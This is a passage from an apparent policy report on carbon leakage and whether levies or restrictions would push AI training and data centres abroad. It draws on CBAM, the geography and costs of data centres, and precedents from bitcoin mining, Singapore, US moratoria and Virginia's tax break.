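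If the company swaps the two mills' customers, the charge falls to €40 million. The emissions embedded in Europe's imports fall from 2 million tonnes to 0.5 million, but the company still emits 2.5 million tonnes in total. Economists call this reshuffling, and it also weakens the protection against relocation, because a European mill that emits 2.0 tonnes competes with imports that bear a quarter of its carbon cost.

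Verification doesn't prevent reshuffling, because the company can report the emissions of both mills accurately. California, which charges for the carbon in imported electricity, formally bans the practice, but to enforce the ban a regulator has to work out where the power would have gone without the charge. The EU could charge all steel from a country at that country's average emissions, but clean mills there would then get no reward for being clean.

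Reshuffling has limits, since a company can send Europe only as much clean steel as it makes, and its clean mill may not make the grades European customers need. If demand for clean steel exceeds supply, its price will rise, giving companies a reason to build more clean mills. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) notes that producers able to invest in low-carbon goods may gain an advantage in the EU market. Reshuffling is therefore most harmful where plenty of clean capacity already exists and mostly serves customers outside Europe.

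### Steel inside finished goods

A border charge on steel but not on things made of steel can move leakage further down the supply chain. If screws were exempt, for example, a European screw factory would pay more for its steel, while a foreign competitor could buy untaxed steel and ship its screws to Europe. CBAM covered screws and some other simple steel products from the start, but makers of many other goods faced this problem.

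On 1 December 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the scheme (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that the charge will cover 417 more products from 1 January 2028. These are mostly industrial components and, on average, almost 80% steel and aluminium. The scheme would then cover €265 billion of imports a year, up from €111 billion. Both institutions still have to adopt the agreement formally.

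A product qualifies if it meets three tests:

- Carbon accounts for at least 5% of its cost.
- Imports make up at least 10% of the EU market.
- Its production causes at least 150,000 tonnes of CO2.

The cost test leaves out complex goods whose carbon cost is less than 5% of their price. A €2,500 component containing a tonne of the example steel would have a full carbon cost of €160, or 6.4%, so it would be covered. A €30,000 car with the same amount of steel would have a carbon cost of about 0.5%. The car is not charged, but such a small saving would be unlikely to persuade a manufacturer to move its factory. The omission matters more for goods just below the 5% line, especially if their makers have thin profit margins.

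The agreement also lets the EU temporarily exempt goods in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm its internal market, according to *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (Reuters, 2026). Parliament had wanted to remove this safeguard (Silva, 2026, *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*). An exemption could help buyers during a shortage. But a company deciding whether to build a steelworks in Europe has to plan for decades, and a charge that the EU can suspend offers less protection over that time.

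### Trading partners' objections

India and South Africa have repeatedly objected to the EU applying its carbon price to imports, and the dispute resurfaced at the COP30 climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. Critics consider the charge unfair to poorer countries, which have contributed less to climate change and still need to develop their industries. Richer countries accepted a greater share of the effort under the UN climate agreements, but CBAM applies the same price per tonne to everyone. The complaint about who pays is supported by UNCTAD's simulation, in which the border charge lowers incomes in developing countries by $5.9 billion and raises them in developed countries by $2.5 billion.

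Trading partners can also object that the EU gives credit only for explicit carbon prices. If a government orders its mills to replace their coal furnaces, the lower emissions reduce the charge, but the mills get no credit for the cost of the new furnaces. The EU could answer that crediting every foreign regulation would require it to put a price on each one, and that producers who don't sell to Europe owe nothing. It could also address the complaint about fairness by returning the revenue to poorer exporting countries. Companies would still have the same incentive to stay in Europe, because the charge on each shipment wouldn't change.

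### Is it legal under WTO rules?

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country may not tax imports more heavily than similar domestic goods or favour one member's goods over another's. But it may collect a charge at the border equivalent to an internal tax on the same kind of product. Defenders of CBAM argue that it is such a charge, because importers and European mills pay the same price per tonne of CO2.

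Opponents can reply that the ETS taxes a factory's emissions, not the steel itself, so the rule on internal taxes doesn't apply. They can also argue that steel is the same product however much CO2 its maker emitted, so CBAM charges similar goods differently. The credit for foreign carbon prices adds another difficulty, because importers can owe different amounts at the EU's border on identical steel from two countries. The EU's defence is that the total carbon cost is the same when you include what the producer paid at home.

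Free allocation is the most obvious source of unequal treatment. If European mills kept their free allowances while importers paid in full, the EU would be protecting its industry twice. Deducting free allocation from the import charge largely avoids this, and the European Commission maintains that phasing out free allocation as the charge is phased in complies with WTO rules. But some inequality remains. In 2026 a European mill that emits 1.0 tonne per tonne of steel could sell its spare 0.365 of an allowance for about €29, while an importer of equally clean steel would owe nothing but receive no such payment.

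Even if CBAM breaks the WTO's basic rules, the EU can rely on exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve exhaustible natural resources. In a 1998 dispute over American restrictions on shrimp, the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the resource exception could cover measures to protect sea turtles from accidental capture by fishing boats. So a measure can qualify even if it concerns how a good is produced. But the United States lost in 1998 because it had applied its rules inflexibly and treated some countries better than others. The ruling helps the EU defend charging for emissions, but it also strengthens the case of countries that accuse the EU of ignoring their circumstances.

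An export rebate would be harder to defend under WTO rules. The rules let governments refund indirect taxes, such as value added tax, on exported goods, but it is unclear whether the cost of emissions allowances counts as an indirect tax. The environmental exceptions may not help either, because a rebate makes it cheaper to export carbon-intensive goods.

Russia began a WTO dispute over CBAM in May 2025 by requesting consultations with the EU. No WTO panel had ruled on a carbon border charge by the time importers became liable in January 2026. Even a ruling might not settle the question, because the losing government can block it by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

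## What ties frontier AI training to a place?

A country can impose a charge on imported steel at the border because someone has to ship the steel to its buyers, but a trained AI model is a file that can be sent over a network. A model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry to another country in about 27 minutes.

The data centre doesn't have to be near the model's users either. *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?* (Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German Environment Agency, notes that training is a batch job, with nobody waiting for a reply. Even a live conversation with a finished model can tolerate a delay of about 300 milliseconds, and the study cites a videoconference that stayed within that limit over a 27,000 km connection.

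Frontier AI training is tied to a place by its equipment, its electricity supply and the governments that control access to both. The strength of these ties depends on how much time a company has to move. Within days, it can send a training job to an existing cluster of chips abroad. Within months, it can ship chips to another country, and within years it can build its next data centre there. It could also try to move its headquarters and researchers.

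### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI data centres using satellite images and building permits, listed 99 of them in late 2026. Together they can draw 20.4 gigawatts (GW), nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The five largest are all in the United States:

| Site | State | Power for computing | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
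| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Ohio | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 |

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the next record-holding sites to be American too: Google's Goodnight site in Texas, a site at Cedar Rapids in Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana. Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028. An H100 equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

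National shares are less certain, because the database covered only 44% of the world's AI compute in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts the American share of advanced AI clusters in 2025 at about three quarters, China's at 14% and the EU's at under 5%. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, regardless of where it was located.

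China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips. It generated nearly two and a half times as much power as the United States in 2024, yet Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor.

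Europe, by contrast, can buy the chips but has few large sites to put them in. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* reports that, as of March 2026, a planned 1 GW supercomputer in France had got no further than a memorandum of understanding. The EU has promised up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each, but construction had not begun by June.

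The largest project in the Gulf is OpenAI's 1 GW Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. The region's governments can approve projects quickly and direct state-owned utilities to supply them. But in March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged another in Bahrain, and its military has threatened the Stargate site. Power could also run short, since ten 1 GW sites running all year would use about 88 terawatt-hours (TWh), and the Gulf states generated just over 800 TWh in 2023.

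Malaysia has also become a significant location. Epoch AI puts the Nusajaya site in Johor Bahru at 473 MW, which makes it one of the largest outside the United States.

### What a large site costs

A typical 1 GW AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. With the up-front cost spread over the life of the equipment, Epoch AI's model gives a total of $8.5 million a year for each megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the site. That total divides roughly as follows:

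| Cost | Per year | Share | Could a foreign site lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the AI chips | $5.1 billion | 60% | Hardly, because prices are similar worldwide |
| Buildings, power equipment, cooling and other up-front costs | $2.5 billion | 29% | Somewhat, where labour and land are cheaper |
| Running costs, including electricity | $0.9 billion | 11% | Yes, but few places have much cheaper power than Texas |

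Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that American data centres pay about 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a site that drew 1 GW all year would pay about $660 million, or 8% of the total cost. Even free electricity abroad would save no more than that. Schmid and colleagues say electricity costs two to three times as much in the EU as in the United States, which would raise the bill to $1.3–2 billion.

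Good chips can matter more than cheap electricity. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* concludes that American data centres are much more cost-efficient than Chinese ones, even though electricity is cheaper in China.

Tax is one cost that a foreign government can cut substantially. India offers data centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues think could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars.

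These figures leave out the developers' own staff. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* compares spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. At all three, compute cost more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined. Training abroad wouldn't lower salaries much, because researchers can run experiments on a cluster in another country without moving there.

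### Sending a job to a cluster abroad

To move a training job, a company rents another cluster and sends it the program, the training data and, if the run has already started, the latest saved copy of the weights. Finding a cluster with enough free chips is harder than sending the files. The transfer usually costs little compared with the computing, though very large datasets can be slow and expensive to send.

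Schmid and colleagues estimated how much of the world's AI work could move this way. They put AI's electricity use in 2024 at 43 TWh and assumed that training and inference each accounted for half. They judged that 60% of training and 40% of inference could run somewhere else:

43 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 21.5 TWh

So half the load was movable. But the experts they interviewed said that AI chips were already at least 80% occupied, so the spare capacity was at most:

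43 × (1 − 0.8) = 8.6 TWh

The smaller number sets the limit, so only a fifth of AI's load could have moved at short notice.

The study assumes that AI will use 304 TWh in 2028, with 30% going to training, and that half of training and 35% of inference will be movable. Those inputs give a movable load of about 120 TWh. The study reports 138.3 TWh, which is the result of swapping the shares of training and inference. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because spare capacity would still limit the movable load to 60.8 TWh.

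The movable shares are assumptions, since Schmid and colleagues found no measurements to base them on. Limited spare capacity abroad is also less of a constraint than it looks, because a developer can outbid whoever is using a foreign cluster. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a developer could displace a lot of other work. Two companies could also swap without any idle chips, with one sending a training run abroad and the other bringing inference back.

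Long contracts and security concerns make such deals harder. The operator of a foreign cluster could copy a model's weights or fail to stop others from stealing them, so a frontier developer can't use just any data centre with enough chips. Privacy law may also keep some training data, such as medical records, in the country where a hospital collected it.

### Why the German study expected moderate leakage

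Schmid and colleagues asked whether carbon prices, which raise the cost of electricity, would drive AI computing out of countries that have them. They expected only moderate leakage. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, and companies in a fast-growing industry care more about getting enough compute than about saving on power. They can also pass much of the extra cost on to customers.

The study's figures for Germany support this. Schmid and colleagues estimate that the rise in the European carbon price from 2018 to 2021 added about €220 million to German data centres' electricity bills in 2022, which totalled roughly €2 billion. The same electricity would have cost about €750 million in the United States. If that gap of €1.25 billion hadn't driven these data centres out, the €220 million from the carbon price was unlikely to. One expert told them that the European energy crisis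 of 2022–23 had caused no major shift to rented data centres outside Europe. But most of these data centres did ordinary computing, often for customers nearby, and AI training is easier to move.

Schmid and colleagues finished the study in December 2024, and several of its inputs are now out of date:

- It assumes that AI computing has the same geography as large data centres in general, which gives the United States only 42%.
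- At the average load Epoch AI reports, 60–80% of capacity, the 99 sites in its database would use 107–143 TWh a year. That is about three times the study's estimate for all AI in 2024.
- The even split between training and inference, and the 80% occupancy, describe the market of 2024 at best.
- Its figure for energy, 4–6% of the cost of developing a model, comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, and describes GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both models from 2023.

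Energy is still a small part of the cost of training, so the argument about carbon prices holds. It doesn't apply to a compute levy, because a government could charge that on the whole cost of training, not only the electricity.

### Splitting a run across distant sites

A company that can't find one big site abroad might use several smaller ones. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data. The sites regularly exchange and combine the changes to their copies.

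For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange involves about 2 terabytes per site, which takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds. If the sites exchange changes after every step and wait for the transfer to finish, their chips will be idle 94% of the time. If they exchange changes only every 500 steps, the transfers add only about 3% to the length of the run. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. Engineers can also compress the changes or let training continue while the data travels.

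Other methods divide the model itself, with each site holding some of its layers or part of each layer. The sites must then exchange intermediate results during every training step. This is much harder over long distances, because a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through optical fibre, however much data the cable can carry.

Google trained Gemini Ultra across several of its data centres in 2023, so a frontier training run doesn't have to fit in one building. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated a run across three continents, but the model had only 10 billion weights. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, on a company blog, repeats a Chinese claim that a network linking 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That isn't evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model over the network.

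Companies with private high-speed links between their own sites can probably split a frontier training run between them today. It is less clear that they could do so across rented clusters in several countries without losing much efficiency. They also still want very large sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But part of that demand is for inference, so it doesn't prove that training has to be concentrated.

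Much of a developer's research computing would be easier to spread across several sites. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute. Much of the rest goes on experiments, many of them small enough to run on separate clusters.

### Shipping the chips

Moving installed chips means shutting down the servers, shipping them and reconnecting them in a building with enough power and cooling. Freight costs little compared with the lost computing time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Three months out of use would cost its owner almost $600 million in revenue.

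Chips that haven't been installed yet are much cheaper to redirect. Builders usually receive them near the end of construction, and owners replace them every three to six years. A company that wanted to leave a country could therefore keep running its old chips there and send their replacements elsewhere. It would still need a powered building to put them in, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company's biggest problem is a shortage of power.

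Buying a second set of chips abroad isn't easy either. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A developer can't expand faster than the memory makers do.

Governments can also stop a company from shipping its chips abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that American law treats moving controlled chips out of the country as an export, even if they stay with the same owner. The president can tighten the rules without Congress. Smugglers have moved chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need to move millions, which would be very hard to hide.

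Export licences can matter more than any difference in cost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States allowed three million Nvidia H200 chips into China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028.

### Siting the next data centre

New sites are the most mobile part of the industry, because a company can build its next one in another country without moving anything it has already built. New investment was similarly mobile for firms facing a carbon price. The main drawback of going elsewhere is delay, since the wait for power and permits differs from country to country.

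Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries. They estimate that getting from approval to first operation would take 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. For individual projects, GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range of just over a year to 3.6 years among the large sites in Epoch AI's database.

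Delay is expensive because the site earns nothing while competitors are already selling computing time or training better models. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs an American site more than a doubling of its electricity price:

| Change to a 100 MW American site | Loss over its lifetime |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
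| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |

Connecting to the grid causes much of the delay. New data centres can wait up to seven years for a connection in Germany or northern Virginia, and up to ten in the Netherlands. Many American developers avoid the queue by installing gas turbines on site, which can save a year or more. But GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028, and generating power on site becomes harder when a data centre needs several gigawatts.

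Slow construction matters even more at the frontier. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in the 18 months between the American and German estimates. A German site that would have matched the record if built as fast as an American one would therefore open at about a sixth of the record.

The best locations differ much less. In the Carnegie model, a site in the UAE is worth only 3.5% more than an American one. A one-year delay, worth about 5.5%, would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A tax that cost about as much could presumably do the same. In the model, a prolonged war in the Gulf would put the UAE 7.8% behind the United States.

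But the model depends on uncertain assumptions about prices and demand, and a 100 MW site is no longer large enough for frontier training. A country that can power one such site may not be able to host the whole industry. A company could quite easily put its next site in Finland, for example, but not its next thirty. Epoch AI calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that 30 GW of AI data centres would take up about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's.

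### Moving the company and its researchers

An AI developer can move its headquarters without moving its computing, or the reverse. It could register in Canada and keep renting data centres in Texas, or stay in San Francisco and train its models in Abu Dhabi. Moving only its headquarters might let it escape a levy on American companies, but not one on American data centres.

AI researchers can travel easily, but they need vast computing resources that few places outside the United States can provide. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who often move between competing companies, even when their employers offer enormous pay. Leicht compares the roughly one million Amazon chips that Anthropic was due to use at a single project with about 57,000 AI chips in all of the EU's public supercomputers.

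In early 2026, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar the company from contracts with the Pentagon and with other defence contractors. Some Europeans suggested that Anthropic should move to Europe. Leicht thought that impossible in the short term, because the company also depended on American investors and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The dispute weakened another of Anthropic's ties to the United States, its government contracts, but did not give the company a workable alternative location.

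Redwood Research argues that the American government could stop a company from leaving. Besides controlling chip exports, the president can use emergency economic powers to freeze assets and stop transactions with foreigners. A company that defied such an order would lose access to American banks and to any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States, and its managers could go to prison.

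On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* doubts that export controls currently cover model weights, and notes that a company could move to Europe while still using American data centres. Redwood Research replies to the second point that the US government would then keep its leverage over the company. That leverage matters to a company trying to escape American control, but less to one that only wants a lower tax bill. The argument is also only about the United States. Britain or France would find it much harder to stop a developer from leaving, because neither controls the supply of chips or the banks that handle dollars.

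## What happened when governments restricted computing in one place?

No government has put a large levy on AI training, so the closest evidence on how readily training would move comes from bans, pauses and tax breaks that affected other kinds of computing. Many bitcoin miners left China within months of a ban. Data centre operators have mostly kept their existing sites and built new ones elsewhere, which takes years.

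### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that guess answers to a numerical puzzle, and the network rewards a successful guess with new coins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s), or billions of billions of guesses per second. In September 2019 China had about three quarters of the world's hashrate. The government ordered miners to stop in June 2021, but China's share had already been shrinking for some time, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*.

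The world's hashrate fell by 38% that month. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, notes that this was roughly China's share before the ban, which suggests that Chinese miners all switched off at once. Other countries' shares then rose quickly:

| Share of world hashrate | Before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 38% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
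| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The world total fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June. By 21 December it had recovered to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). It reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022.

These figures allow a crude estimate of the leakage rate. If the total before the ban was about 194 EH/s, China had 74 and the rest of the world 120. The January figures imply about 40 in China and 148 elsewhere. Mining therefore fell by 34 EH/s in China and rose by 28 abroad:

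28 / 34 = 82%

The true rate was probably lower, because mining outside China was growing anyway. American hashrate rose by two thirds in the first half of 2021.

Bitcoin mining could have recovered worldwide even if no Chinese machine had left the country. The network issues new coins at a nearly fixed rate, however many machines compete for them. When the Chinese machines shut down, every other miner earned more, which helped pay for new machines. A shortage of AI chips also raises rental prices, but customers can respond by using less computing.

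Some of the mining probably never left China. Reported Chinese hashrate was zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 EH/s in September. Cambridge's researchers get these locations from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the rewards. A miner can disguise its location by routing its connection through another country. The researchers doubt that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month, and think it more likely that many miners had kept going while hiding their location.

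The national figures suggest that Chinese machines were counted as foreign in August. They imply that mining outside China fell from about 121 EH/s in August to about 106 EH/s in September, just as mining in China reappeared in the data. By January, China was doing roughly half as much mining as before the ban.

Mining machines are among the most portable computing hardware. Each works on its own and exchanges only small messages with its pool, so an owner can truck a few hundred of them to any shed with cheap power. AI training chips need fast links to thousands of others. They are also harder to hide, because they can't easily be split among small, scattered sites with off-grid electricity, as China's underground miners did with their machines. Installed AI hardware is therefore unlikely to move faster than mining machines did. Training itself could move faster, because a developer can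 send a job to a cluster abroad without shipping any chips.

The ban also gave miners a stronger reason to leave than a levy would, because they couldn't pay to keep mining there. Miners also ran into limits in the places they moved to. Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked in October 2021. Power shortages and an internet shutdown then forced miners to suspend work, and the government went on to raise taxes on mining and begin cracking down on unregistered miners.

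### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

In 2019 Singapore told the data centre industry that it would stop releasing state land for new sites and pause development on state land already in use, because it was worried about how much electricity and water data centres consumed. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) reports that the government had approved 768 megawatts (MW) of computing capacity in the previous five years, up from 307 MW in the five before that. The pause lasted about three years, and since 2022 Singapore has approved new capacity only in small, competitive rounds.

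Across a narrow strait is the Malaysian state of Johor, which had hardly any data centres when the pause began. Its operating capacity has since overtaken what Singapore had in 2021:

| Date | Operating capacity in Johor |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 MW |
| January 2025 | 397 MW |
| July 2025 | 487 MW |
| End of 2025 | Over 900 MW |
| First half of 2026 | 1,110 MW |

The first and fourth figures come from Kontinentalist's *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*, which cites the research firm DC Byte. The second and third come from DC Byte's own reports, *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025) and *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025). The last is a Cushman & Wakefield estimate in Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026). Cushman & Wakefield and DC Byte may count slightly differently.

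The credit rating agency Moody's attributed Malaysia's increased demand directly to the pause, according to The Star's *Moody's Ratings* (2024). By a rough calculation, Singapore's policy could explain about 795 MW of the growth. Singapore had approved 768 MW in five years, or about 154 MW a year. At that rate, it would have approved about 1,075 MW between mid-2019 and mid-2026. It awarded 80 MW in 2023 and, provisionally, 200 MW in 2026, which leaves the shortfall of about 795 MW.

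If the entire shortfall had gone to Johor, it would equal 72% of the capacity now operating there. But Johor has another 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned, and the shortfall is only 19% of operating, under-construction and planned capacity combined. The size of the shortfall also depends on the starting rate. At the slower pace of the earlier five years, it would be just 150 MW.

The shortfall could also have been larger than 795 MW. The five years with 768 MW of approvals included more than a year of the pause, so the normal approval rate was higher, and demand for AI computing has grown sharply since. But Singapore is short of land and power, and operators in Johor typically plan campuses of 200 to 300 MW. Singapore's total capacity was about 1,000 MW in 2021, so it could not have hosted many campuses of that size even without the pause.

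The Indonesian island of Batam is also close to Singapore, and operators considered it, but it had only 8 MW of data centre capacity operating in mid-2025. One operator that had bought land in both Batam and Johor, Malaysia, told Kontinentalist that it built in Johor first because approvals were quicker. Malaysia also offered generous tax exemptions and faster electricity connections. Malaysia's policies did much to determine where companies went after Singapore's pause gave them a reason to look elsewhere.

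Operators kept using their Singapore buildings. Capacity there was 1,072 MW in January 2025, slightly more than in 2021, because several projects still opened during the pause, according to JLL, a property firm. Growth moved to Johor, but slowly at first, and Johor had 10 MW two years into the pause.

In 2025, higher electricity rates threatened to raise data centres' operating costs in Johor by 10–14%. w.media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up* reports that the property consultancy Knight Frank found regional operators still wanted to enter the market. Running costs are about 11% of the total cost of an AI data centre, so an increase of that size adds only 1.1–1.5% to the total.

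Much of Johor's business isn't AI training. In the first half of 2025, social media accounted for 61% of demand for new leases, according to TechNode Global. Companies that serve users in the region have a reason to stay near Singapore's network connections. DC Byte expects Singapore to keep work that needs quick responses, while training clusters that use a lot of power go to its neighbours. A training cluster could also go much further away, so Johor's gains may understate how far AI training would move.

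### America's moratoria in 2026

By August 2026, most American states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Residents worried about electricity bills, water and noise. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* counts more than 300 such measures, while Burke's *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback* counts more than 500. Most of these measures are temporary and give officials time to write standards.

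Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) reports that New York imposed a one-year moratorium on permits for the largest data centers. Texas stopped approving new grid connections in August while it audited the queue. On 21 September it also froze environmental permits, which blocked developers who had planned to avoid the grid by generating power on site. In October, Oregon paused air and water permits until July 2027.

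SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centre construction, checked the affected projects one by one. In October it found about 21 GW of planned capacity in areas with moratoria, excluding the Texas permit freeze. It expected delays to only 2.3 GW of this, or 11%, across three projects. The other projects were on sites the moratoria didn't cover, already had their permits, or wouldn't need them until the moratoria ended. For comparison, the firm expected 38 GW to open in 2027.

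The Texas freeze could matter far more than the local moratoria. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), SemiAnalysis's own account, estimates that the United States will add 62 GW of capacity in 2028, most of it not yet under construction, with close to 30% in Texas. Texas's share is about 18 GW, eight times the capacity that the local moratoria were expected to delay. The grid operator planned to file its audit on 10 December, but the filing would not automatically restart permits. If Texas waited for new legislation, the freeze could last close to a year.

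Evidence that projects have moved is scarce. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may take their proposals to neighbouring districts with weaker rules, but doesn't count any cases. A North Carolina county lost a planned $19.2 billion campus after local opposition and talk of a two-year moratorium. TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026) describes the developer giving up the site, with no replacement elsewhere. There is also no well-documented case of a project leaving the United States because of a moratorium.

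This doesn't show that data centres are immobile. Waiting out a six-month pause is usually cheaper than starting again in another state, but developers can't wait out a permanent levy. Developers also consider many sites at once. If a developer drops a county from its list and builds in another state, the data centre has still gone elsewhere, even though no project has visibly moved.

Delays also have many other causes. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, before most of these moratoria existed. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in November, partly because of delays to 5.8 GW of American capacity, not all of which should be attributed to moratoria.

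Local rules can also be short-lived. Hill County, apparently the first Texas county to pass a data center moratorium, replaced it with a checklist of requirements after a lawsuit (Goldenstein 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*).

A checklist resembles a levy more than a moratorium does. Barkin and colleagues similarly distinguish politicians who want a pause from those who want conditions, such as making developers pay for grid upgrades. SemiAnalysis is much less worried about conditions, because a developer can pay, change its cooling design and carry on. By the same reasoning, a moderate compute levy might displace less activity than a ban on permits, even though the levy would last longer.

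### What Virginia's tax break reveals

Tax breaks offer another way to estimate how readily data centres move. Data centres that come to a state only because of a tax exemption would presumably stay away if the state taxed them. Northern Virginia is the world's largest data centre market, and the state has exempted data centres' equipment from sales tax since 2010. The exemption saved them $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Fredericksburg Free Press, and Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026) puts the cost to the state at $1.9 billion a year.

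The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates programmes for Virginia's legislature, estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to the state without it. The commission's 2024 study found that roughly 90% of the industry used the exemption. This is a separate finding, because a company can use a tax break that made no difference to its plans.

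The 90% figure may be too high. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) itself lists other reasons for the region's success, including fibre networks, cheap and reliable power, land and nearby customers. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, losing state tax incentives costs a site's owner much less than a one-year delay, so a company would accept the tax if every alternative meant waiting a year longer.

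But many other states offer similar exemptions, and some can connect a new site just as quickly. A company choosing among them has little reason to pick one that charges a tax the others don't. The 90% figure may still be too high, but a large figure is plausible for a choice between Virginia and Ohio. It is weak evidence about a choice between the United States and another country, because the company would also face different permits, export rules and security risks there.

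If 90% of the investment depends on the exemption, ending it would eventually raise only about $190 million of the $1.9 billion. If 20% does, ending it would raise about $1.5 billion. In either case, revenue would be higher in the early years because existing sites would stay and their owners would pay tax on replacement servers.

Cardinal News points out that the only sure way to learn who would leave is to end the exemption. Virginia's latest budget took a milder step, keeping the exemption but introducing a tax on electricity used by large data centres, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a research group that wants the exemption repealed. Because the tax applies to existing buildings, companies that respond to it will probably do so mainly by changing where they build next.

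### Rules that keep data at home

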